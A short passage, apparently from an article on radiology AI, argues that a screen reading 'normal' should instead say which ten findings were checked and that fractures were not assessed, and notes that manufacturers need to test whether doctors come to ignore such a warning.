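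Better wording would reduce the disagreement and take little effort. The screen could show "none of the ten listed findings detected; fractures not assessed" instead of "normal". Manufacturers would still need to test whether this changes how doctors read the film, because people soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on every image.
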